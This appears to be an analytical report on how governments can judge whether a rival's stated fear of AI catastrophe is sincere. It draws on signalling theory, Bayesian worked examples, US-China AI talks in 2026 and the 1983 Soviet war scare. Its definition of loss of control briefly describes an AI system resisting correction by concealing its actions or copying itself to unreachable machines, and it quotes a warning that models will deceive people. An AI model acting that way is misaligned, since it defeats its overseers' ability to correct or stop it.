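# Signals and indices in judging a government's professed fear of AI catastrophe

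## What is the difference between a signal and an index, and what fear is being judged?

Signals and indices are two kinds of evidence that one government can use to work out what another believes. Robert Jervis (1940–2021), an American political scientist who spent much of his career studying how states deceive and misread each other, introduced the distinction in 1970. A signal is a statement or action that a government uses to try to shape an observer's beliefs, and it is equally easy to produce whether the government is honest or not. An index (plural indices) is behaviour that observers believe is linked to a government's real beliefs or capabilities and is hard to fake.

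Governments competing over artificial intelligence (AI) now need this distinction in practice. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump that China and the United States should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to compare notes on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

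The American and Chinese governments each have to decide whether the other really fears an AI catastrophe. If American officials think China's fear is real, they can expect China to hold back a dangerous system for its own sake, and an agreement to slow down would need less policing. If they think the fear is faked, the same agreement looks like a way to make the United States slow down alone. Chinese officials have to make the same judgment about the United States.

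The fear being judged is a sincere belief in the risk, strong enough to change what a government does when no rival is watching. The observer, meaning the government or analyst who draws the inference, never sees this belief directly. Officials in the same government also disagree. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent had spoken openly of differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over restrictions on AI chips before playing them down in November. "A government's belief" is therefore shorthand for whichever belief governs its decisions.

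### Where the two terms come from

Jervis set out the distinction between signals and indices in his first book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. An "image" there is the picture that others hold of a state, and he asked how states project images, true or false, and how others check them. Half a century later, in his career memoir *How I Got Here*, Jervis (2020) conceded that a title about signalling and deception would have been much better.

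A signal gets its meaning from convention. When a government recalls its ambassador, other governments understand the gesture because diplomats long ago settled what it means, but a government that is only pretending to be angry can do it just as well. An index is behavior from which an observer infers that the picture the government presents is true, because the government would have had great trouble behaving that way if it were false. Words can also be an index if the observer has good reason to think the speaker was not talking for the observer's benefit.

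A story in the memoir fits the idea, although Jervis does not tell it to illustrate his terms. He grew up a Brooklyn Dodgers fan, and in 1951 a home run by Bobby Thomson of the Giants knocked the Dodgers out of the play-offs. It later came out that the Giants had stolen the Dodgers' sign, so Thomson knew a fastball was coming. A catcher and pitcher have no reason to lie to each other, so a batter who can read the catcher's sign learns more than he would from anything the pitcher shouted at him. The theft works only while it stays secret, because a team that knows about it can flash a false sign.

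Jervis built the book on the work of two thinkers. The economist Thomas Schelling had asked how a state can make a threat believable. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), had studied how people manage the impression they make in ordinary company and how others see through it. Goffman separated the expressions a person gives, mainly in words, from the expressions a person gives off, which others treat as symptoms. In one of his examples, a crofter's wife in Shetland serves local dishes to a visitor from the mainland. She listens politely to his praise and, to check whether he means it, watches how fast he lifts his fork. Jervis applied this distinction to diplomacy, where governments judge each other by both kinds of expression.

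The book also interested Michael Spence, then one of Schelling's doctoral students in economics. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence credited Jervis with both terms and applied them to hiring. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be and has to judge by visible attributes. Spence called the attributes an applicant can change, such as education, signals, and those an applicant cannot change, such as race and sex, indices. Age is also an index because, although it changes, the applicant cannot control it.

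Spence thought his usage was close enough to Jervis's to justify the borrowing, but the difference matters a good deal when judging governments. For Spence, an attribute is an index if the applicant cannot alter it. Almost nothing a government does about AI would meet that test, because orders, appointments and budgets are all choices. Jervis's test depends on what the observer believes. A government could in principle stage a secret order to its own officials, but the order is still an index for anyone who thinks staging it would be too difficult or disruptive to be worthwhile.

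### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

In *Robert Jervis*, a profile of his colleague published in 2000, the political scientist Jack Snyder wrote that scholars now commonly refer to Jervis's signals and indices as "cheap talk" and "costly signals". He described indices as "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". That phrase gives two separate reasons to believe what one sees, which are that it is costly and that it is closely connected with what the government is or thinks. A message can be costly without that connection, and revealing behaviour can cost nothing.

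Cheap talk consists of statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker, whether true or false. The usual advice is to disregard it because, as the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo sets out in *International Security*, governments with good and bad intentions alike can take an action that requires no sacrifice, so it provides no credible information about what either will do.

The advice is a little too strong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that we can expect honest signals when sender and receiver want the same outcome or will deal with each other repeatedly. Someone who points to your lost keys doesn't need to prove good faith by making a sacrifice. If China and the United States both feared an AI system that nobody could stop, each would gain by saying so truthfully, and words alone might be enough. But the observer is trying to find out whether they share that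 fear, so can't assume it. Even if both governments were afraid, their interests would only partly align, because each would also gain if only the other slowed down.

A costly signal is a deliberate message made more credible by the cost of sending it. Spence worked out when the cost has this effect. In his example, workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer. Education teaches them nothing useful, but *y* units of it cost the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else.

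Workers who skip the education end up with 1. A less productive worker who gets it ends up with 2 − *y\**, and so skips it whenever *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker who gets it ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, and so gets it whenever *y\** is below 2. If the employer requires a level *y\** between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education. If education instead cost everybody *y*, both kinds would compare 2 − *y\** with 1 and make the same choice, so the employer would learn nothing from it, however high the fees.

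So expense alone proves little. The act has to be more expensive for the pretender than for the sincere. This can happen with governments: one that dreads a powerful system gets something back when it gives the system up, namely the safety it wanted, while a pretender gives up the same system and gets back only the good opinion of others. A state visit takes up a great deal of presidential time, but it takes up the same amount whether or not the president means what he says. (Costly signals come in several types, and they do not all persuade for the same reason.)

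An index can convey information without being intended as a message. The encyclopedia gives the example of an injured deer, whose limp lets a wolf infer that it is easy prey. Biologists call the limp a cue, because the deer doesn't benefit when the wolf notices it. They also use the term "index signals" for deliberate displays that are hard to fake, such as a nightclub bouncer flexing his biceps. Jervis's indices include both. The limp is the better model for judging a government's private beliefs. The equivalent is conduct that officials had their own reasons for and that a foreign observer happens to see.

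A costly signal would be as informative as any index if no government would ever send it unless it was frightened. An observer should still ask whom the behaviour was for, because a government chooses what to put in its messages.

An index depends on what the observer believes, so the observer can be wrong about it. The behaviour may have been staged, or it may have been genuine but had a different cause from the one the observer inferred. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis stressed that what actors perceive often differs both from reality and from what other actors perceive. He also found, in Snyder's summary of his work on the psychology of foreign policy, that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see and to overestimate how far an opponent intends the harm it causes. An official who already thinks of China as a schemer will tend to mistake real Chinese alarm for a scheme.

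Employers can correct such mistakes. In Spence's model, the employer hires a worker, learns how productive the worker is, and revises his beliefs before the next round. Spence notes one exception in a footnote. If a certain type of applicant never turns up, the employer gets no data and can hold a false belief about that type indefinitely. Governments that judge each other's fears are closer to this exception, because they seldom learn what the rival really believed, and when they do, it tends to be from archives, decades later. Jervis made this point about Vietnam, where documents published afterwards showed how much contemporaries could not see.

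In another footnote, Spence noted that a qualification may sort applicants for one kind of job but not another, because its cost may be related to one ability and not to others. Similarly, an expensive precaution may show that a government fears something without showing what it fears.

### Loss of control and its neighbours

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. Both conditions are necessary, so a program that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off does not count. The feared case is a capable system that pursues something its operators did not want and resists correction, for instance by concealing what it is doing or copying itself to machines they cannot reach.

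Officials also use the words "safety" and "security" for several other dangers. One is misuse, in which a person controls an AI system and uses it to do harm. Most cyberattacks with AI are misuse. When Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, he was complaining about tools that did what someone told them to do. A system that broke into other computers without being told to, and that its developers could not stop, would be a different danger, even if the damage looked the same to the victim.

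Job loss is even less like the feared catastrophe, because it would result from AI that works exactly as its owners wish. More jobs might be lost as owners get better at controlling the AI.

An authoritarian government also faces the danger that AI will loosen its hold on information, for example through a chatbot that discusses forbidden subjects with millions of citizens. The ruling party would certainly call this a problem of control, but it would be a problem of the party's control over the public. The company that runs the chatbot can still retrain it or turn it off.

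Military command needs separate treatment from loss of control, because the two governments often discuss them together. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Such a rule forbids people to hand a decision to a machine. A government might want it because it distrusts machines, because it doesn't want a general to start a war by delegating the decision, or because it wants its rival to accept the same limit. Loss of control, however, could begin in a company laboratory with no weapons involved.

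Some official statements are precise enough to tell these dangers apart. In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and he listed the prevention of "abuses and malicious use" separately from the aim of keeping AI under human control. The passages appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements. Whoever drafted the speech knew the difference between misuse and loss of control, but the wording doesn't show whether the fear behind it is equally distinct.

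### What the two governments have said

Xi's speech followed similar statements by other Chinese officials. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse", and that people must remain able to press a stop button at critical moments. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that everyone ignores. That July, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework of AI governance as soon as possible.

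All of these statements come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collection, which MIRI selected to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI. They establish what Chinese officials have said, but not how often officials said the opposite or nothing. The collection also includes warnings from scientists, which don't establish that the government shares their alarm. Andrew Yao, for example, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

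Beijing has used similar language for three years, so it did not invent the theme for its 2026 summits with Trump. The repetition shows little else, because repeating a claim is easy. The statements also tend to come with requests. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, where China would have a strong voice, and a government that wanted only that voice could have written the same text.

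Washington has professed less fear. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump has said the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China. In September 2026, after agreeing with Xi on a system for AI alerts, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent has gone further than Trump in talking about shared risks, but in November he too argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models. A Chinese analyst therefore has less professed fear to test, and must also consider that American officials could be more worried than they say.

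US and Chinese officials also discussed AI at trade talks in the United States that September. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that this was the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington ended the next day, and both governments then announced that they had agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

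The two published versions use different names for the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House version has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council's has "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also has "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the whole technology, so the American wording is not an admission of extreme risk. A reader could take it for one because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The White House said that both sides had agreed to the new name, but the Chinese wording shows that the two governments differ about what they agreed.

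Neither version commits anyone to develop AI more slowly. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

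On 10 November, Bessent said the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. He said the purpose was to protect against shared risks and "a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

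Xi and Trump did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen. In Xinhua's account, Xi spoke of guarding against its security risks and keeping it under human control, while Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The only definite result reported publicly came from the American side. Bessent announced on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement. Neither it nor the report of Bessent's remarks mentions a session of the dialogue itself, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel, though officials may have met without publicity.

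The dialogue and the channel are weak evidence of fear. A government gives up almost nothing by announcing them, and one worried about trade or an accidental military crisis would have wanted them just as much as one worried about runaway AI. Use of the channel would be more informative. A government that warned its rival about a serious failure in one of its own models would be revealing an embarrassing and possibly exploitable fact, and it is hard to see why it would do that without real concern.

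A government might profess a fear it lacks because doing so requires no sacrifice and may persuade a rival to slow down. It might also hope to gain a larger say in global rules, or to justify controls over companies and speech that it wants for other reasons. Conversely, a frightened government in a race may prefer to hide its fear from its rival.

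## How much can one piece of behaviour reveal about a government's beliefs?

It is more useful to ask how much more likely a piece of behaviour would be from a government that feared AI catastrophe than from one that did not, than to ask whether the behaviour is consistent with real fear. Nearly all behaviour is consistent with it, and an unafraid government might do almost anything about AI that a frightened one would. Either could give a speech about the danger, sign a declaration or open a safety institute.

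The likelihood ratio measures how much one piece of behaviour reveals about whether a government's fear is sincere. It is the probability of the behaviour if the fear is sincere, divided by its probability if the fear is not sincere. Behaviour with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's opinion.

### A worked example

In this example, where all the numbers are illustrative, 100 governments profess to fear a loss of control, and an analyst thinks that 30 of them mean it. Each can sign a public declaration about the danger. Signing demands little of a government, so the analyst puts the probability of signing at 0.9 for a sincere government and 0.8 for an insincere one. On those estimates, 27 of the 30 sincere governments and 56 of the other 70 would sign. Of the 83 that sign, 27 are sincere, so a signature raises the probability of sincerity from 30% to about 33%.

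China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reproduces the passage.

Now suppose that each government can instead do something expensive, such as halting its leading laboratory's most advanced project for six months. The analyst thinks a sincere government would do this with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 6. Then 18 of the 30 sincere governments act, as do 7 of the 70 insincere ones, so the probability that a government that acts is sincere is 18 in 25, or 72%.

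The result depends most on the probability that an insincere government would halt the project, which is also the hardest figure to estimate because there is no good record of past pretenders to count. If that figure is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the probability that the government is sincere falls from 72% to 46%. Raising the probability that a sincere government would halt the project from 0.6 to 0.9 only increases the result from 72% to 79%. Analysts should therefore put most of their effort into working out what an insincere government would do.

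The result also depends on how likely the analyst thought it was that the fear was real before seeing the evidence. An analyst who began at 5% would reach only 24% after seeing the same halt, so two analysts can agree about how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the fear is real.

The example is also flawed because "insincere" covers two different kinds of government. Some are bluffing, while others are taking a real precaution for another reason, perhaps because they worry about cyberattacks or want to control what chatbots tell their citizens. Suppose the analyst separates the two and starts with 30% for sincere fear, 40% for a bluff and 30% for another motive. A government with another motive may be just as willing to halt the project as a frightened one, so the probability of the halt is 0.6 for both and 0.1 for a bluffer. Out of 100 governments, 18 frightened ones,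 4 bluffers and 18 with another motive would halt the project. After seeing a halt, the analyst should therefore put sincere fear at 45%, a bluff at 10% and another motive at 45%.

The halt has nearly ruled out a bluff, which had been the most likely explanation. It doesn't help distinguish the two real motives, which were equally likely before the halt and still are. An analyst who forgot about the third group would have reported 72%.

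Even if a second act with the same three probabilities were independent of the first, it would leave about 49% for sincere fear, 2% for a bluff and 49% for another motive, and no number of further such acts could push the probability of sincere fear above a half. The analyst needs behaviour that a frightened government would find much more worthwhile than a censor would. Suppose the government rehearses how to shut down a model that has copied itself to machines abroad, and the probability of this is 0.5 for a frightened government, 0.05 for a bluffer and 0.1 for a government with another motive. Starting from 45%, 10% and 45%, the rehearsal raises the probability of sincere fear to about 82%.

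The political scientist Brandon Yoder treats the same difficulty as a general problem in relations between states. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) he compares it to an equation with two unknowns, because an observer can't work out what a state wants on one issue without knowing how much it cares about the others. China's push for control of the South China Sea could be about natural resources, regional military power, shipping routes or national identity, and the United States would worry a lot about some of these and hardly at all about others. Yoder adds that a state with something to hide will misreport its motive. A government that restricts AI to censor it has a strong reason to say it fears losing control, because a rival might share that fear.

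### When a pretender would not copy the act

An analyst can do better than guess how often pretenders act, by asking what acting would be worth to them. Suppose an act costs a government *c*. In return the government gets the value of the act itself, such as the extra safety, and also gets *b*, the benefit of being believed, such as a rival that agrees to slow down. Write *s* for the value that a sincere government places on the act itself, and *i* for the value that an insincere one places on it. The act separates the two when

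*s* + *b* ≥ *c* > *i* + *b*.

For a sincere government, the value it places on the act itself and the gain from being believed together outweigh the act's downsides, but for an insincere government they do not.

Suppose an act costs any government 10, and the act itself is worth 7 to a sincere government and 1 to a pretender. If being believed is worth less than 3, neither government acts. If it is worth at least 3 but less than 9, only the sincere government acts, so the observer can tell which kind of government it is. At 9 or more, both act, and the observer can't tell them apart. So an act that is good evidence when being believed brings a small reward can become worthless as evidence once a large concession is on offer.

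Raising the cost for everyone doesn't make the test better at telling the two governments apart, just as it didn't help Spence's employer tell applicants apart. At a cost of 14, the range in which only the sincere government acts runs from 7 to 13. The range has moved but is still 6 units wide, which is the difference between what the act is worth to the two governments.

In the strongest case, *s* is at least as large as *c*. If the act were worth 12 to the sincere government, that government would accept the cost of 10 even with nobody watching, which is what sincere fear means here. A pretender that thought nobody was watching would not act, because the act would be worth only 1 to it.

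The worked example used probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 rather than 1 and 0 because real governments don't behave so predictably. Their officials disagree, some frightened governments lack the power to act, and some that feign fear misjudge the consequences of bluffing.

### Four kinds of cost

Most of the theory about costly signals comes from the study of military threats. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by paying at once for something like mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that voters at home will punish them for breaking.

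Troops cost money whether or not the leader means to use them, whereas a leader who makes a public promise is penalized only for breaking it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands with a public promise, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that it is a puzzle why the reasoning that eliminates bluffing in the model does not eliminate it in every real case. An observer would therefore be wrong to take the model literally and set the probability of a bluff at zero.

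Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, noticed that these two kinds of cost differ in when the sender pays and in whether the amount depends on what the sender does later. Those two differences allow four kinds of cost, and Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) named the other two. Installment costs fall due later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. The sender pays reducible costs now but can offset them later by following through. Quek's example is a bomb shelter, which is a waste of money in peacetime but saves lives in a war.

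In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large test facilities; licensing of AI algorithms |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only a sender that backs down pays | Public commitments to test AI models |
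| Installment costs | Later | No | Continued verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: a sender that follows through recovers some of it | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

The study also includes case studies of military AI, the American promotion of "democratic AI" and companies' releases of large language models. CSET was mainly advising governments that want to be believed, and it warned them that some signals are unintentional, that a signal can cost its sender more than planned, and that companies may weigh costs differently from the states they are based in.

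The examples deserve more scepticism. CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. That describes tied hands much better than sunk costs, which the sender bears regardless. Several of the examples also have an obvious other use. A government that wants to censor chatbots would license algorithms anyway, and a company that understands its own model can probably sell a better product. These measures have a cost, but their other benefits would offset much of it, even for a government with no fear of losing control.

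Reducible costs are the most promising of the four for judging fear, because the government recoups the money only if it was right to worry. Quek recounts that Carl Spaatz, a former US Air Force chief of staff, thought that whether the Soviet Union was building civilian shelters could be "one of the most significant indicators of its intentions". During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Nikita Khrushchev saw the report shortly before he decided to write to President Kennedy to propose a peaceful settlement. Quek counts the hospital order as a signal, but it would be an index if nobody in Washington meant Moscow to find out about it.

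Even a shelter is ambiguous evidence, since a government might build one because it expects an attack or because it plans to launch one. The equivalent for AI would be spending that is useful only if a system escapes human control. There is little such spending, because most safety work also makes products more reliable.

### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

A government that professes fear of AI is usually trying to convince its rival that they want the same thing, not to threaten it. Political scientists call this reassurance. In Kydd's model (*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, 2000), trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation.

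Suppose a government offers to slow its laboratories first, for three months, and to continue if its rival follows. It risks losing three months of progress for nothing. A frightened government might accept the risk, because a slowdown on both sides is worth a great deal to it. A pretender doesn't value the mutual slowdown, so for a pretender the offer makes sense only if the rival is likely to slow down alone. (Laboratory experiments by Yoder and Haynes (2020) support the direction of the effects that Kydd predicted.)

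Yoder is less hopeful, although he doesn't think reassurance is impossible. He points out that a rising state has a strong motive to behave well while it is weak and may behave differently once nobody can constrain it. Honest states may also avoid restraint, because it leaves them exposed to third countries. A government that sincerely feared AI might still refuse to slow down because it feared its rival more, and an observer who judged it by whether it slowed down would wrongly conclude that it didn't fear AI.

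Tied-hands signals are also less informative here. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but Yoder cites experiments in which they punished broken assurances less, or not at all. An American president could easily promise to slow AI development, race ahead of China instead, and win voters' approval for it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the main work on AI and costly signals since the CSET study, examines a related problem, how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest consider the four kinds of cost and find that sunk and installment costs fail. An aggressive state can exploit its rivals' trust later, so it gains more from that trust than a restrained state does and will accept any such cost that a restrained state would. Tied hands are too weak on their own, since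 a state that had come to dominate the world would hardly care about its reputation. They think reducible costs are more promising. For instance, the United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word.

A government that faked fear and persuaded its rival to slow down might win a lasting lead, so it could gain more from being believed than a sincere government would. But halting a project can itself make a frightened government safer, which is not true of a merely restrained one. Suppose that the halt is worth 7 to a frightened government and 1 to a pretender, and that being believed is worth 5 to the first and 9 to the second. The totals are 12 and 10, so a halt that requires a sacrifice of 11 still separates them. If being believed were worth 12 to the pretender, its total would be 13, and it would accept any sacrifice that the frightened government would. The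 observer has to judge whether the safety that a frightened government gains from the halt is larger than the extra benefit that a pretender would get from being believed.

Patell and Guest also stress that intentions change, because leaders are replaced and a leader may want different things after gaining more power. Evidence of fear therefore goes out of date. A halt in 2026 would be evidence about the officials who ordered it, but weaker evidence about whoever holds their posts in 2029.

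A government can lose something by being believed, which gives an observer some basis for judging whether it means what it says. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes how Russia asked Germany in 1876 what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The answer took no effort to give and no public audience heard it, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. Trager's explanation is that sending such a message risks a breach in the whole relationship, so a state would not do it lightly.

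Something similar could work for professed fear. If every government that said it feared AI immediately received an offer of mutual inspections, saying so would be riskier for a government that was only pretending, because it would have to accept the inspectors or explain why it refused. A government that was truly afraid might also refuse, because inspectors can steal secrets.

### Four tests for an indicator

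The candidate indices in the rest of this report (internal directives, personnel decisions, safety compute and delays to national champions) are all domestic actions. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that a leader's domestic choices can influence the leader's international reputation, perhaps as much as past foreign policy decisions do, which is some reason to look at domestic behaviour. But a government also has the most control over what outsiders see of its actions at home. The arithmetic and the separating condition lead to four tests.

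Behaviour is stronger evidence that a government fears AI catastrophe if a government without that fear would lose more by doing the same thing, after subtracting everything it would gain. A billion-dollar testing centre might cost a pretender very little overall if it also helps companies sell their models. Being believed is also a gain, so the same act is weaker evidence just before a summit at which a rival might make concessions.

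**Access that does not depend on the sender.** Even a genuine document can be weak evidence if the government chose which one the observer would see. Suppose that a given internal memo would express alarm about AI with probability 0.6 in a frightened government and 0.1 in an unfrightened one. If the observer picked a memo at random and found it alarmed, the likelihood ratio would be 6. But if the government searched a file of ten unrelated memos for an alarmed one to show, the ratio would fall to about 1.5, because an unfrightened government has about a 65% chance of finding at least one and a frightened government is almost certain to. The probability of sincerity would then rise from 30% to only 40%.

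The test of **specificity** is whether a government with a different worry would have done the same. It addresses the third motive in the worked example. Expense does not help here, because a censor or a cyber-defence agency may be willing to spend just as much. The observer has to look at details, such as which failures officials tested for and what they told laboratories to do if a model resisted shutdown.

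A government's behaviour reveals more about its beliefs when it thinks nobody is watching, because it then has no reason to put on a show. Whether a government knows it is watched is separate from whether it grants access. A satellite can photograph a data centre without anyone's permission, but the people who built the data centre know about satellites. And a government may hand over an old document that its officials wrote without expecting foreigners to read it. The wording is then honest, but the government's choice of which document to release is still suspect.

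Few indicators will do well on all four tests. The tests are still useful when an indicator fails one, because each failure has its own consequence. If an act is easy to fake, the government may still be bluffing. An unspecific act can rule out bluffing and still leave the analyst's estimate at 45%. If the government chose what to reveal, or knew it was being watched, the analyst should raise the estimate of how often a pretender would produce the same evidence.

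### Evidence with a common cause, and evidence that is missing

Likelihood ratios from several pieces of behaviour can be multiplied only if each piece would be as surprising from an insincere government after the others had appeared as it would be on its own. Suppose an observer sees an alarmed directive, then the appointment of a safety expert, then a new budget for safety compute, and gives each a ratio of 6. Multiplying all three raises a 30% belief that the government is sincere to 99%. But if one order from the top produced all three, the appointment and the budget add no evidence, and the belief should stay at the 72% that the directive alone supports.

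Most cases fall somewhere in between. An insincere government that has issued the directive might still make the appointment with probability 0.8, to keep up appearances, and a sincere one with probability 0.9. The appointment then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, no higher than the public declaration's, and raises the probability that the government is sincere from 72% to about 74%.

Several apparent signs of fear are weaker evidence when they share a cause other than the fear itself. One propaganda campaign can produce a dozen speeches, and one cyberattack can lead several ministries to tighten their rules in the same month. Several newspapers can report the same order from the same unnamed official, which gives the observer only one source. The Chinese statements that MIRI collected have a similar weakness, because officials in a disciplined party repeat the leader's line. The tenth speech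 about keeping AI under control therefore adds very little to the second.

An observer who suspects that several actions have a common cause can look for evidence from people who don't answer to the same office or gain from the same policy. If a provincial government spent its own money on safety before the central government told it to, that would be stronger evidence than another ministry following orders.

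The same arithmetic applies to missing evidence. In the worked example, 12 of the 30 sincere governments and 63 of the 70 insincere ones do not halt the project. If the observer would certainly have noticed a halt, seeing none lowers the probability of sincerity from 30% to 16%. If the observer would have noticed only one halt in ten, the probability falls only to 29%. So before drawing a conclusion from missing evidence, the observer has to estimate how likely that evidence was to come out if it existed.

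When a declaration is easy to sign, refusing can reveal more than signing. Signing raised the probability that the government was sincere by about three points. Refusing would have lowered it to 18%, because with these numbers only 3 of the 30 sincere governments refuse, against 14 of the 70 insincere ones. A government may therefore find it awkward not to sign, even though signing proves almost nothing.

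That result depends on sincere governments being willing to speak, and some may not be. Trager shows that a state determined to fight may keep quiet about it, even when speaking up would avoid a war, because a warning would give its opponent time to prepare. A government frightened of its own AI could have a similar reason for silence if it expects its rival to treat the fear as a weakness and speed up. When a government might have this reason, its silence is little evidence that it is unafraid.

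A lack of visible action counts most against a government's professed fear when a frightened government would have acted for its own sake and outsiders would hardly have missed it. If a country publishes a detailed research budget every year and it never includes money for controlling advanced AI, that is real evidence against the fear its leaders profess. Finding no sign of such work at a ministry whose papers never leak is almost no evidence, because outsiders would be unlikely to see the work even if it existed.

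## How well have governments judged a rival's professed fear before?

In 1983 Soviet leaders said that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. The United States intended no such attack, so American officials had to decide whether Soviet leaders were afraid or only wanted to frighten others. The officials disagreed at the time, and historians who have read many of the secret files still do. The Americans eventually had much of the evidence an observer could want, including secret orders, a spy who had read them, and intelligence that Soviet crews were arming aircraft.

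US-Soviet relations had been getting worse for years. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and on 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. NATO, the Western alliance, was about to station new American missiles in Western Europe, including the Pershing II. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a year-long review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House on intelligence, reports that the Soviets calculated the Pershing II would cut the warning of a first strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The review also notes that the missile could not reach Moscow from West Germany, because its range was 1,800 kilometres. Sources in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, put the range at 2,500 kilometres, so the Soviet fear could have been sincere and still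 rested partly on a mistake.

### What Soviet leaders said

In 1983 Moscow accused Reagan and his advisers of "madness" and "criminality". American analysts could easily see why it might do so even if it wasn't afraid. Talk of war could strengthen the European peace movement, stop the missile deployments, and damage Reagan's chances of re-election in 1984.

Past behaviour seemed to support the analysts. At a meeting described in the CIA's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report*, participants compared the campaign to Soviet war talk in the 1920s and around 1950, which they thought Moscow had used mostly to manipulate people at home and abroad. One participant strongly disagreed about those earlier scares, and his objection was a good one. Past campaigns can't show how often Moscow pretends unless someone has established that it was pretending during them.

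Leaders' private statements should be more revealing. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, who then ran the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, and became the country's leader in November 1982, spoke with the head of East Germany's secret police. He said the Americans were arming for a war but did not want to begin one. He thought they wanted enough military superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, draws on the record of this conversation in the East German files. Andropov did not mean any American to hear him, so his words come close to an index in Jervis's sense, and they suggest that he feared being outmatched more than being attacked. But he said this more than two years before the crisis.

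There is also private evidence on the other side. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes reports that officials across the Soviet Union read out a letter from Andropov at closed party meetings, declaring that the motherland was truly in danger. The letter was meant for party members rather than foreigners, but leaders can have reasons to alarm their own people too. In August 1984 American analysts pointed out that hostility to the West gave Soviet leaders a convenient reason to demand more discipline and sacrifice at home. An observer who asks whom a statement was for therefore has to consider the speaker's own citizens as well as his rivals.

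Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, wondered why Moscow had not raised such a serious fear through diplomatic channels. The question was reasonable, but the Kremlin had refused months earlier to receive an emissary with a message from Reagan, so its silence may have reflected only how bad relations were.

### What the KGB told its officers

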